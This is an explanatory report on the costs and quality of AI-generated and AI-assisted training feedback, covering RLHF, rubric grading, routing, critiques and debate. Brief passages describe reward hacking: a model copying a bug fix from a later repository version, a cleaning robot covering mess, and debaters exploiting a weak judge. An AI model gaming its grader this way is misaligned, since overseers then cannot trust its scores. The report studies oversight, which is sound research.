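# Does cheaper AI-assisted feedback buy more training data or harder supervision?

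## What is AI-assisted feedback, and what can the money it saves buy?

Developers train large language models first on a very large body of text and then on feedback, meaning judgments of the models' own work. A judgment may be that one answer is better than another, that an essay deserves a six, or that a program passed its tests. Each judgment of one example is called a label. People used to supply most labels, and developers paid for their time. Models now supply many labels or help people supply them, and many kinds now cost far less. A developer can spend the savings on more labels of the same kind or on harder supervision, which is feedback on work whose quality is slow, costly or difficult to judge, such as a research plan or a long legal analysis.

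### How developers train a model on feedback

Fine-tuning means training an already trained model further on a smaller, chosen set of data. OpenAI set the pattern with InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). OpenAI hired 40 contractors to write good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and the team trained the older model GPT-3 to imitate these demonstrations. The contractors then ranked several of the model's answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. Each ranking yields preference comparisons, which are labels marking the better of two answers to the same prompt. The team used these comparisons to train a reward model, a second network that scores new answers. Finally, the language model answered 31,000 prompts that had no human labels, the reward model scored the answers, and an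 algorithm adjusted the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. This last step is called reinforcement learning, or RL.

A reward model usually learns scores from comparisons using a simple rule. If answer A has the score $r_A$ and answer B the score $r_B$, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is $1/(1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)})$. Equal scores mean an even chance, and a lead of two points means 88%. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the contractors' choices as closely as possible. The developer pays for each comparison once, and the reward model can then score any number of new answers. Training with human labels also improved answers enough that raters preferred those of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

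Some tasks need no reward model. An RL task is a prompt with an automatic grader, and the software it runs in is its environment. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people in the industry for the research group Epoch AI. One example they give is a code repository with a bug, where the grader runs the tests; another is a copy of Excel, where the grader compares the model's pivot table with a reference solution. The model makes many attempts at each task, and training reinforces what it did in the higher-scoring ones. If every attempt fails or every attempt succeeds, there are no higher-scoring attempts to reinforce. The people interviewed worried most about reward hacking, which means getting a high score from the grader without doing the task as intended. For instance, a model that is supposed to fix a bug can look up the fix in a later version of the same repository.

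*Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) puts the trade-off plainly: reward models trained on preferences apply broadly but can be opaque, while automatic checks are reliable but need an outcome that a machine can check. Rubrics, written lists of criteria against which a person or a model scores an answer, are an attempt to get some of both. Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026), in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, set out how a rubric becomes a score. Each criterion $j$ has a weight $w_j$, positive for a virtue and negative for a fault. A grading model returns a verdict $V_j$, which is 1 if the answer meets the criterion and 0 if it does not, and the score is

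$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j V_j}{\sum_{j:\,w_j>0} w_j}$$

Suppose a rubric for medical advice gives 5 points for sending the reader to a doctor, 3 for asking about other medicines and −4 for naming an unsafe dose. An answer that sends the reader to a doctor but also names an unsafe dose gets 1 of 8 possible points, a score of 0.125. An expert can write such criteria once, and a cheap model can apply them to thousands of answers. Models can also write the criteria. *ARES* (2026) describes an automatic method that turned raw documents into 100,000 tasks with rubrics.

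### Labels from models, and labels from people with help

AI feedback consists of labels that a model produces with no person judging the individual example. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic used it to train an assistant to avoid harmful answers. They gave a model a conversation, two possible replies and one of 16 written principles, and had it choose the reply that better fitted the principle. In the basic version, they used the model's probabilities for the two replies as the label. This produced 182,831 comparisons on harmlessness. The researchers wrote the principles, and people still supplied 135,296 comparisons on helpfulness.

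In AI-assisted human feedback, a person gives the label and a model helps, perhaps by drafting a label or listing flaws. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked paid raters to decide whether single sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate. In one version, an assistant searched the web and showed the rater the evidence it found, without giving a verdict.

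The same assistant could also rate sentences without a person, so a developer can mix the two kinds of feedback. Jain and colleagues accepted the model's rating wherever its confidence was high and left the other 280 of 1,918 sentences, about 15%, to people.

AI assistance can also affect the quality of human labels. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) found in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* that assisted raters corrected the model's errors less often, even where their overall accuracy rose. Some labels that a developer counts as human judgment may therefore repeat a model's mistake.

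### Hard to do and hard to judge

The price of a label depends on how much work it takes to judge an answer, which can be very different from the work it takes to produce one. A mathematics competition problem may take a strong student hours to solve, but if the answer is a number, anyone with the answer key can mark it in a second. Strategic advice is harder to judge than to write. A model can take only moments to write a fluent page on whether a firm should enter a new market, but a judge would have to know the firm and the market to tell whether the page is any good, and might still have to wait two years to see what happened.

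Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of Verification and Verifier's Law*, gives sudoku as an example of a task that is slow to solve but quick to check, and a factual essay as an example of one that is quick to write but slow to check. Preparation can make a task easier to check. A competition problem is easy to mark only because somebody worked out the answer beforehand, and a program is easy to check only once somebody has written good tests. The developer still pays for expensive judgment in these cases, but does so in advance. A lawyer who spends a day writing a rubric for contract analysis is providing harder supervision, even if a model later applies the rubric for a fraction of a cent.

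A single piece of work can also be easy to judge in some respects and hard in others. One researcher told Barber and Denain that many programs may pass the same tests even though some make better design decisions than others. Finding what tests miss takes time and knowledge. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024) reports that contractors reviewing code spent a median of 50 minutes on a task and sometimes lacked the knowledge the program required.

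Models have advanced fastest on tasks that are easy to check. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, found continued exponential gains in some abilities in November 2026, but when it had models design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between performance on verifiable and on open-ended tasks. A shortage of good feedback on open-ended work is a plausible cause, but probably not the only one. Open-ended work also tends to be longer and vaguer, and the performance gap alone isn't enough to separate these causes.

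### Where the question comes from

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) used the term "scalable oversight" for the problem of supervising a system when careful judgment is expensive. Its running example is a robot that cleans an office. The designers want the robot to maximize how happy the user would be after inspecting the result closely for a few hours. They can't get that judgment for every training example, so they use quicker signals, such as whether the user seems happy or whether any dirt is visible. A robot that learns from visible dirt can score well by covering the mess. To work within a "limited oversight budget", the paper proposed combining a few thorough judgments with many quick ones. In the simplest experiment it suggested, a system would see its true reward on a random 10% of its attempts and would have to learn nearly as fast as if it saw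 the reward every time.

In this form the problem is cost, and Mallen and Belrose (2024) still treat it that way in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, which aims to make high-quality supervision cheaper. Other writers add difficulty to cost, or put it first. The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) names both the expense of frequent human evaluation and the complexity of what people have to evaluate. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) describes the usual formal assumption as a function that is hard for people to compute but easy for an AI. If so, paying an unaided judge for more hours will not help much.

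Jain and colleagues prefer the term "amplified oversight" because "scalable oversight" can also mean oversight of a large number of inputs. The two meanings correspond to a practical choice. When a technique makes oversight more efficient, a developer has to choose between getting more judgments and getting judgments of harder things.

Bai and colleagues hoped AI supervision would let people concentrate on a small amount of focused, high-quality oversight. Their own experiment, however, used automation to produce more data. Models wrote 140,335 of the 182,831 prompts behind the harmlessness labels, and nearly a million additional prompts for the RL stage. Because the experiment was designed to test how little human input the method could work with, it provides little evidence about what a company would do with the money saved.

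### What a saving can buy

If a developer's bill for labels falls by half, the most direct use of the money is to buy more labels of the same kind and difficulty. Cheaper labels may even lead the developer to buy so many more that the saving disappears, a case of what economists call the rebound effect.

The developer can also pay for more careful labels on the same tasks, by hiring experts or asking several people instead of one. In Jain and colleagues' study, single human ratings were right 75.1% of the time, and a majority vote over the several ratings of each sentence was right 80.6%. A fifth opinion on whether a sentence is true makes the label more reliable, but it doesn't make the supervision harder, because the task is the same. Harder supervision would mean paying for labels on tasks that are harder to judge, such as whether a proposed experiment is worth running.

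The developer can also keep the money or spend it on computing power, which is a far larger expense than feedback. Barber and Denain cite a projection of about $19 billion for OpenAI's research and development computing in 2026, and a report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion in a year on RL environments. A developer could move a large saving on labels into computing without anyone outside the company noticing.

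One can check which of these happened by looking at the share of labels that are hard to judge, the share of spending that goes to them, or the total amount spent on them. These measures can give different answers. In the invented example below, an easy label costs $1 at first and then $0.10, while a hard label costs $100 throughout.

| What the developer does | Easy labels | Hard labels | Hard share of labels | Hard share of spending | Spending on hard labels |
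|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point, easy labels at $1 | 100,000 | 1,000 | 1.0% | 50% | $100,000 |
| Buys the same labels and keeps the saving | 100,000 | 1,000 | 1.0% | 91% | $100,000 |
| Keeps its budget and buys more of both | 800,000 | 1,200 | 0.15% | 60% | $120,000 |
| Doubles its budget, mostly for easy labels | 2,600,000 | 1,400 | 0.05% | 35% | $140,000 |

The developer that keeps its saving has not changed its supervision, yet the hard share of its spending rises from 50% to 91% because everything else got cheaper. For the developer that doubles its budget, hard judgments fall as a share of both spending and labels, even though it buys 400 more of them than before. The share of labels describes the mixture a model is trained on, which may matter for what it learns, but it will fall in almost every case where easy labels become cheap. Absolute spending is the best of the three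 measures for judging whether money reaches harder supervision.

Even absolute spending can mislead if AI also makes hard labels cheaper. If a model's help cut the price of a hard label from $100 to $50, the developer could buy the same 1,000 labels for $50,000. Its spending on hard labels would halve with no loss of supervision, so a spending figure means little without the price per label.

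## How much has AI cut the cost of a label?

When a contractor labels an example, the developer pays for more than the verdict. The contractor has to read the material and weigh it, and sometimes writes down a reason. Someone else checks a share of the labels, and someone has to recruit the contractors, train them and write their instructions. If $n$ people label each example, one finished label costs roughly

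$$C = n\,w\,(t_{\text{read}} + t_{\text{judge}} + t_{\text{reason}}) + q + \frac{M}{N}$$

where $w$ is hourly pay, each $t$ is a time in hours, $q$ is the cost of quality control per label, and $M$ is the cost of management and setup, spread over $N$ labels.

Using a model replaces the cost of people's reading and judging time with a small charge for the text it processes. It saves much less on deciding what the labels should mean and checking whether they are right, because people still have to do both. The saving therefore depends on how much of the original cost was reading and judging time, and on how many labels share the fixed costs.

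### The first measurements

*ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks* (Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli, 2023) was an early systematic comparison of ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, with workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks. Both labeled 6,183 tweets and news articles by relevance, topic, stance and framing, using the same instructions as the trained political science students who had already labeled them. ChatGPT matched the students' labels about 25 percentage points more often than the crowd workers did. Each ChatGPT label cost less than $0.003, about a thirtieth of the crowd workers' price, which implies that theirs cost around $0.09.

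The accuracy scores cover only texts on which two students agreed. Pairs of students gave the same label 79% of the time on average, so the scores exclude about a fifth of the labels, presumably the more ambiguous ones. Accuracy also varied between datasets. On the simple question of whether a text was relevant, ChatGPT scored between 59% and 83%. The lowest score was on a set of 2023 tweets, where the model made errors on posts about suspended users because the instructions had no example of them. Better instructions might have fixed that, but writing them is part of the remaining setup cost.

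Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, went a step further and trained models on the labels. The team, from Google, used AI feedback in place of human preference comparisons for three tasks: summarizing Reddit posts, helpful conversation and harmless conversation. An appendix estimates what one summary comparison would cost. The prompt, with the post and two summaries, averaged 830 tokens, the pieces of text that models process, each about three-quarters of an English word. The model wrote 61 tokens of reasoning before choosing. It did this twice, with the summaries in reverse order the second time, because models tend to favor an answer for its position. At GPT-4's prices at the time, the cost was

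$$2 \times \left(830 \times \frac{\$0.03}{1{,}000} + 61 \times \frac{\$0.06}{1{,}000}\right) \approx \$0.06$$

The researchers based the human price on Google Cloud's labeling service, which charged about $0.11 per 50 words. The post and summaries came to 304 words, so a human label cost $0.67. The AI label cost about a twelfth as much. At these rates, labeling all 92,000 comparisons in the summary dataset would have cost about $62,000 with people and $5,500 with a model.

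The human price is a per-word charge for a choice alone, while the AI price also covers a written reason. The reasoning made up only 13% of the AI bill, and it consistently brought the model's choices closer to people's. A contractor might easily take twice as long if asked to write a reason for every choice. Lee and colleagues also left out the cost of training annotators, of hiring experts instead of crowd workers, and of setting up the AI labeling. Setup can matter a lot. When they compared two prompts for the labeling model, the better one raised its agreement with people only from 76.1% to 78.0%, but raters preferred the resulting summaries 59% of the time.

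In this experiment, the cheaper labels mostly didn't produce worse models. Human raters preferred summaries from the model trained on AI feedback to those from a model without RL 71% of the time, compared with 73% for the model trained on human feedback. For helpful conversation, the figures were 63% and 64%. Raters judged 88% of the AI-feedback model's replies harmless, compared with 76% of the human-feedback model's.

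However, reward models trained on AI labels predicted people's choices less accurately than those trained on human labels on all three tasks, by 2.4 to 8.2 percentage points. Some of that gap is expected because the test labels came from the same pool as the human training labels. The tasks were short and familiar, and ordinary raters could judge the results. The experiment is therefore good evidence that AI could replace crowd workers on similar tasks, but it provides little evidence about work that needs a specialist.

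### What one judgment costs now

The result of the same calculation at late 2026 prices varies widely by model. OpenAI charges $10 per million tokens read and $50 per million written for GPT-6 Astra, $2 and $10 for GPT-6 Sol, and $0.10 and $0.50 for GPT-6 Luna. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page lists that model at $8 and $40, and its *Pricing* page lists Claude Opus 5.5 at $4 and $20.

The table below applies these prices to three jobs. The first is the summary comparison with the token counts from 2023. The second adds 1,000 tokens of reasoning to each of the two runs, since current models often reason at length and developers pay for those tokens too. The third is a review of an AI agent's work, based on Anthropic's pricing example of a one-hour coding session with 50,000 tokens of input and 15,000 of output. The calculation assumes that a judge reads all 65,000 tokens once and writes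 2,000.

| Model | Short comparison, brief reason | Short comparison, long reasoning | One-hour coding transcript |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.0002 | $0.001 | $0.008 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $0.005 | $0.023 | $0.15 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $0.009 | $0.047 | $0.30 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $0.018 | $0.093 | $0.60 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $0.023 | $0.117 | $0.75 |

The comparison that cost six cents in 2023 now costs half a cent with a mid-priced model and a fiftieth of a cent with the cheapest, if the model gives only a brief reason. A developer that always uses the most expensive model with long reasoning pays about twice the 2023 price, though it gets a far better judge. The price of output from the top models has fallen only slightly, from the equivalent of $60 per million tokens for GPT-4 to $50 for GPT-6 Astra.

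Prices can also go up. The effective price of Gemini 4 Argon doubled to $4 and $20 when Google Cloud ended a promotion on November 30, 2026. But Anthropic halves its prices for work that can wait, which includes most labeling.

The choice of judge matters most during RL, when every attempt needs a score. A million short comparisons with long reasoning would cost about $117,000 with Astra and $1,200 with Luna. To reduce such costs, *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (Xu, Lu et al., 2025) uses a cheap reward model by default and a strong judge only when the reward model is uncertain.

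The price of expert time has not fallen in the same way. Rates vary widely by field, but $100 an hour is a convenient round number for a specialist. At the 2023 human price, $100 would buy about 150 summary comparisons. With GPT-6 Sol, it now buys 22,000. So even if the specialist's rate has not risen, a developer who hires one gives up almost 150 times as many easy labels as before.

The gap is just as wide for long work. The coding transcript has nearly 49,000 words. At 250 words a minute, a person would need over three hours to read it, which would cost about $325 at the specialist's rate. An AI judge reads it for less than a dollar. In practice, a human reviewer would skim the transcript and might learn more by running the code. These prices don't account for the quality of the judgments.

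### Sending only some examples to people

The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes routing, in which people label a set of challenging examples and a model labels most of the rest. It advises newcomers to try AI feedback first and predicts that larger operations will bring people back in later. It also notes that the low price has let people run experiments they couldn't previously afford, so some of the saving goes toward additional labels at organizations that used to buy none.

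*RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) uses a reward model to identify which AI labels to doubt before anyone has checked them. GPT-4o first labels every pair of answers, and the researchers train a reward model on those labels. They then measure how much higher the reward model scores the answer GPT-4o preferred. A wide gap means the label fits a pattern that runs through the data. A narrow or negative gap means the label conflicts with the pattern or fits none, so it is more likely to be wrong. People label a batch of these doubtful pairs. The researchers train the next reward model on the AI labels with wide gaps and the human labels, repeating each human label four times to give it more weight. After several rounds, the final reward model relabels the whole dataset.

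On Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless conversations, this raised label accuracy from 74.7% to 89.6% with human labels on 6% of the data. On the Reddit summaries, accuracy rose from 78.8% to 88.0% with human labels on 7%. The researchers then trained a small model on each set of labels and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet compare each model's answers with those of a model without preference training. On the conversations, the model trained on mixed labels won 58.1% of the time, compared with 55.7% for all-human labels and 49.2% for all-AI labels. Using the same human effort on randomly chosen pairs gave a win rate of 52.5%, so most of the benefit came from choosing the right pairs.

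The "human" labels in this experiment are existing human labels that a reward model partly revised. The researchers trained the reward model on all of the labels, then flipped the ones it disagreed with, which were 25% of the conversations and 20% of the summaries. They argue that many of the original labels were mistakes, and training on the flipped labels did give better results. But the revision probably made the labels easier for another reward model to recover, so the 6–7% is best read as a favorable case.

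Other methods need a larger human share, such as the 15% in the study by Jain and colleagues. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026) examines preferences that differ from person to person, which a model has to predict from a user's profile. It builds on work by Miranda and colleagues (2025), in which people label selected comparisons and AI labels the rest. With true labels on 20% of comparisons, its method closed 75–86% of the gap between training on AI labels alone and training on true labels alone. This study was also a simulation, with synthetic preferences in place of people's.

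If AI labels everything at a price $c_{AI}$ and people relabel a share $p$ at a price $c_H$, the average cost per label is $c_{AI} + p\,c_H$. With GPT-6 Sol at half a cent, people at $0.67 and a human share of 6%, a label costs about 4.5 cents, 93% less than having people label everything. Human labor makes up nine-tenths of that cost, so even a free model would lower the average only to four cents. The $0.67 is also an average price, but people relabel the difficult cases. If those take three times as long, the average cost rises to about 12.5 cents.

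Routing can also save specialist labor, which is the scarcest kind. *Improving Annotation Quality* (Beck, 2025), a doctoral dissertation at LMU Munich, reports on a project to extract carbon emissions figures from company documents. Combining a model's answers with review by non-experts substantially reduced the need for specialists. However, a careful non-expert can find an emissions figure because it is printed in the document, so the result may not extend to tasks like judging the quality of a research plan, where there is no written answer to find.

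### The checking that remains

A developer that has replaced its annotators still needs to know how often the model is wrong, and the usual way to find out is to have people label a random sample. To measure an error rate $e$ to within a margin $d$, with 95% confidence, the sample needs about

$$n = \frac{1.96^2\, e(1-e)}{d^2}$$

examples. For an error rate near 10% and a margin of two points, that is 864. The number hardly depends on the size of the dataset. If each example takes a specialist three minutes, at $5, the audit costs about $4,300. Spread over 10,000 labels, that is 43 cents each, or nearly a hundred times the price of the AI label. Spread over a million, it is less than half a cent.

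Once a developer has paid for the instructions and the audit, more labels of the same kind cost almost nothing, but a new kind of label needs its own instructions and audit. If a specialist needs an hour for each example, the same audit costs $86,400, however cheap the model is. This gives volume an advantage over harder supervision that the price per judgment doesn't show.

Second opinions help less with models than with people. Jain and colleagues found that a majority vote made human ratings more accurate. But when Lee and colleagues averaged 16 lines of reasoning from the same model, its agreement with people fell from 78.0% to between 72.8% and 76.2%. They suspect that the randomness needed to vary the reasoning also made it worse. More generally, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* calls human data "high-noise and low-bias", and averaging removes noise but not an error that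 a model makes every time. Gilardi and colleagues found that ChatGPT was far more consistent than people, repeating its own label 91% to 97% of the time, but that doesn't mean the labels were right.

The other common check is to show people the AI's label and ask them to correct it. This is cheaper than labeling from scratch, but it relies on people to disagree with the AI when it is wrong. Beck and two coauthors tested this by asking crowd workers to review emissions figures that the researchers had prepared and presented as the work of an AI. Some workers only had to flag a wrong figure, while others also had to enter the right one. The workers with the extra step made fewer corrections and left more errors uncorrected.

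Paying workers for accuracy had no consistent effect, and neither did making the first three figures all correct or all incorrect. Workers who were more skeptical of AI did better, mainly because they left fewer errors uncorrected. Those who spent longer on the task were also more accurate overall, though they changed more correct figures.

This finding is a problem for anyone trying to save money on review, because a reviewer in a hurry will tend to accept a suggestion with one click rather than do the work of correcting it. The effect should be larger where a correction means rewriting a legal argument instead of typing a number, although Beck's experiment didn't test that. Agreement between reviewers doesn't rule out the problem, since, as Beck points out, they may agree because they all saw the same suggestion. A safer check is to have some people label a sample without seeing the AI's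 answer, but the developer then pays the full human price for that sample.

The table collects the estimates. The human costs are 2023 prices for the first three tasks and are based on a specialist rate of $100 an hour for the last two.

| Task | Cost with people | Cost with AI | What still needs a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sort a tweet by topic or stance | About $0.09 | Under $0.003 in 2023 | Defining the categories, labeling a test set |
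| Choose the better of two short summaries | $0.67 | $0.06 in 2023; $0.0002 to $0.12 in 2026 | Setting the criteria, auditing a sample |
| The same, with people labeling the most doubtful 6% | $0.67 | $0.045, or $0.125 if doubtful pairs take three times as long | The doubtful pairs |
| Review a one-hour coding session | About $325 for a full reading | $0.008 to $0.75 | Checking whether the code is good in ways the transcript doesn't show |
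| Give a specialist's verdict that takes an hour | $100 | $100 plus the model's fee, if the specialist must still work through it all | The verdict itself |

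## Can AI help people judge work that is hard to judge?

A developer with money left over can hire a lawyer or a biologist for more hours, but the extra hours are useful only if they produce better verdicts. Several methods aim to get more out of a judge's time. A model can point out flaws in the work or gather evidence about it, two models can argue opposite sides, or an expert can break the judgment into criteria for a model to apply. These methods depend on the help being easier to evaluate than the work, an assumption that Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) spelled out in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*. For instance, confirming that one line of a program contains a bug is easier than searching the whole program for bugs.

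### Critiques written by models

Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI tested model-written critiques on summaries of stories and articles. Each summary covered one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting, and labelers had to list every flaw they could find. Some labelers worked alone, while others saw up to eight critiques, with the ones the model rated most helpful at the top, and could adopt, edit or ignore each one.

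Labelers with this help found about 50% more flaws. They criticized 78% of model-written summaries, compared with 54% for labelers working alone. Because people who see more critiques may accept more bad ones, the researchers also had people write misleading summaries, each with a hidden flaw that its writer knew about. Labelers found the hidden flaw 45% of the time with help and 27% without. The writers judged 71% of the critiques from labelers with help to be valid, compared with 73% from labelers without it, so the extra critiques were about as good as the others.

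Labelers with AI help took slightly longer on each summary because they wrote more. But they made 0.96 valid critiques per misleading summary, compared with 0.62 without it, so the labor cost of each valid critique fell by roughly a third. They still missed the hidden flaw more than half the time.

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* applied the idea to programs. Contractors took code that ChatGPT had written, inserted a subtle bug and described it as if they had found it in a review. They tried to insert bugs that an existing AI critic missed at least one time in three. They then ranked several critiques of the altered code. OpenAI trained a reward model on the rankings and used it to train a critic called CriticGPT. A contractor who can't find a bug can't tell whether a critique has missed it, and planting the bugs avoids this problem.

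Contractors preferred the model-written critiques to human ones 63% of the time on code with naturally occurring errors. CriticGPT also reviewed ChatGPT training answers that a contractor had rated "flawless". Contractors who read its critiques agreed that 24% of the answers it flagged deserved a substantially lower rating. Without a critique, a second contractor gave a similarly poor rating to only 6% of "flawless" answers. This comparison somewhat overstates the critic's benefit, because the 24% covers only answers it had flagged.

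CriticGPT also raised many more false alarms than people did, including bugs that didn't exist. Contractors who started from its critiques removed some of these, so their critiques had fewer false alarms than CriticGPT's own. These were more thorough than the critiques contractors wrote alone but no more thorough than CriticGPT's, so the contractors helped mainly by filtering its output. OpenAI didn't train a coding model on the improved labels, so the experiment doesn't show whether better fault-finding leads to a better model.

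### Evidence, arguments and debate

When a model knows more than its judge, help is useful only if it makes the judge more accurate than someone who simply accepts the model's answer. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 192 people, who each answered four two-choice questions on law, medicine and the invented language Lojban. People were right 55% of the time on their own and 71% after questioning a GPT-3.5 model. But the model's own answers were right 75% of the time, a rate the researchers set through their choice of questions, so people would have done better by copying them.

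Participants who first read the model's arguments for both answers scored 73%, compared with 69% for the rest. That difference could be due to chance, but those who read the arguments did clearly better on the questions the model got wrong. In a second study, people researched GPT-4's long answers online and became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong. Structured research guidance from the model gave no overall advantage.

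Recchia and colleagues also reanalyzed data from a more optimistic 2022 study by Bowman and colleagues, in which people working with a model did better than either alone. They concluded that people had probably benefited from knowing some answers that the model didn't, an advantage that shrinks as models improve.

Jain and colleagues got a better result on the 280 low-confidence sentences that they left to people. The AI rater was right 60.5% of the time on these sentences, compared with 69.3% for individuals without help. The researchers tested nine kinds of help, and only search results with quoted evidence significantly raised overall accuracy, to 73.3%. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict helped people when the AI was right but misled them when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly canceled out.

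When several people with AI help voted on each of these sentences and the AI rated the rest, accuracy on the whole set was 91.3%, compared with 89.3% when the people had no help and 87.7% for the AI alone. Human judgment on about 15% of the sentences removed about 29% of the AI's errors. This is the clearest case of human effort improving accuracy beyond what the model achieved alone.

In a later round, however, evidence no longer improved raters' accuracy on the hard sentences, and showing them the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate. These raters had more practice and scored 82.7% on the full set without help, up from 75.1%. A developer might get as much from keeping experienced raters as from building an assistant for new ones.

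A more ambitious kind of help is debate, in which two copies of a model defend opposite answers and a judge decides which is right. This should help the judge if false claims are harder to defend than to refute. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 people on unfamiliar topics in science and technology. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides, with three turns of up to 100 words each. The researchers arranged for about half of the judges to start with a false belief about the general topic, which is why accuracy before the debate was only 41.3%. After the debate, it was 57.6%. One-sided advice from the same model did not improve accuracy, which went from 51.3% to 48.8%. When the researchers combined several people's verdicts, weighted by confidence, debate raised accuracy from 45.8% to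 65.3%.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) likewise found debate better than one-sided advice for judging claims about COVID-19. There, an adviser who disagreed with the judge reduced accuracy from 62.8% to 58.7%.

But 57.6% is only modestly better than guessing. Five commercial models that Carro and colleagues used as judges answered the same kinds of questions with 85% to 93% accuracy before seeing any debate. For these questions, a developer would get better labels more cheaply by asking a model directly. Debate is more useful when there is reason to distrust a model's direct answer, and questions that models already answer well are a poor test of whether it helps in those cases.

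Replacing the human judge with a cheap model isn't a safe way to save money either. Debate raised GPT-5.2's judging accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4% but lowered that of the small model Gemma-3-4B from 72.3% to 47.5%. Carro and colleagues credit *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) with the first evidence that training with debate reduces reward hacking compared with ordinary AI feedback, but they also cite an experiment in which debaters learned to exploit a weaker judge.

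### Work without an answer key

Most of these experiments used planted flaws or questions with known answers so that researchers could score the judges. A developer who wants feedback on a research plan usually has neither. Peer review is closer to the developer's situation. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed human and AI reviews of papers from Nature-family journals. They found that 81.8% of the points raised only by AI reviewers were correct, so AI can raise valid points that even a panel of experts misses.

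AI reviews don't replace a panel of human reviewers, though. Three AI reviewers covered 83% of the parts of a paper that human reviewers discussed, but made only about 46% of the specific criticisms the humans made. The overlap between AI reviewers was also higher, at 20.9% compared with 3.4% between humans, so a second or third AI review probably adds less than the first. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports a survey with 5,834 responses at the AAAI-26 conference, in which participants preferred AI reviews on several criteria, including technical accuracy. That is evidence that people find the reviews useful, but it doesn't establish that the criticisms are right.

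More thorough review can also take longer. *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide* (2026) describes people checking AI-made video ads for errors in how they showed a product. With AI findings on screen, the majority of reviewers marked the product as shown incorrectly in 58% of scenes. Without the findings, individual reviewers marked it that way in 26% of scenes on average. The median review took 4.1 minutes with the findings and 2.9 minutes without them. Some of the extra marks may be real errors that people had missed, and some may be AI suggestions that reviewers accepted too readily.

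AI help raised accuracy most reliably when it gave people something specific to check, such as a quotation or a particular bug. Giving them a verdict to accept or reject helped less and sometimes did harm. Neither kind of help made people much faster, so a developer who wants to save a lot of expert time has to stop asking experts about every answer.

### Writing the criteria once

With a rubric, experts help set the criteria at the start, and AI can then apply them. For HealthBench, a test of medical answers that OpenAI released in 2025, 262 doctors helped create 5,000 realistic scenarios with about 48,000 criteria, or nearly ten per scenario. GPT-4.1 scores the answers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*.

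*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used the same approach for training. Each prompt had its own rubric with 7 to 20 criteria. The model being trained wrote 16 answers to each prompt, and GPT-4o-mini scored them against the rubric. On HealthBench, the best version scored up to 31% higher than a model trained on simple 1-to-10 ratings from the same grader.

If writing a rubric costs $F$ and a model charges $g$ to score one answer, the average cost of scoring $n$ answers is

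$$\frac{F}{n} + g$$

Suppose a lawyer who charges $100 an hour spends four hours writing a rubric for one contract problem, at a cost of $400. Grading a single answer would take the lawyer half an hour and cost $50. If training goes through the problem five times and uses 16 answers each time, there are 80 answers to score. A grader such as GPT-6 Sol might read 3,000 tokens and write 1,000 for each answer, at a cost of 1.6 cents. Including the rubric, the average is then $5.02 per answer, about a tenth of the lawyer's price, and the total is lower than the lawyer's from the ninth answer on. With 800 answers, the average falls to about 52 cents.

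However, each $400 rubric can only be used to grade answers to one problem, so rubrics for ten thousand such problems would cost $4 million. Gunjal and colleagues tried one list of general criteria for every prompt, but it did worse than specific rubrics because it missed what each prompt required. Difficult work can also need longer rubrics. Huxiu's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), an article on Chinese data companies, reports that experts divide some tasks into 40 or 50 criteria, and occasionally more than 100, which raises the price.

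Models write better rubrics when they have a good answer to work from. In another test by Gunjal and colleagues, training with human-written rubrics gave a HealthBench score of 34.8%. Model-written rubrics gave 35.9% when the model writing them had a reference answer and 32.0% when it didn't. An expert may therefore need to write only a good answer, which could take less time than writing a full rubric. This doesn't help with problems where even experts struggle to write a good answer.

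### Do model graders agree with experts?

The saving is worthwhile only if the model applies the criteria roughly as an expert would. OpenAI found that GPT-4.1 agreed with doctors on HealthBench about as well as doctors agreed with one another. *MeditronFO* (2026) repeated the comparison with a smaller, freely available model, Gemma-4-31B, on 29,511 judgments of whether an answer met a criterion. The model's agreement with the doctors was 0.698 on macro F1, which gives equal weight to met and unmet criteria and has a maximum of 1. The doctors' agreement with one another was 0.672.

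Matching doctors is a modest standard when the doctors disagree this much. A grader that meets it can save doctors time without much loss of reliability on a single criterion, but this doesn't show that its verdicts are more accurate than a careful expert's.

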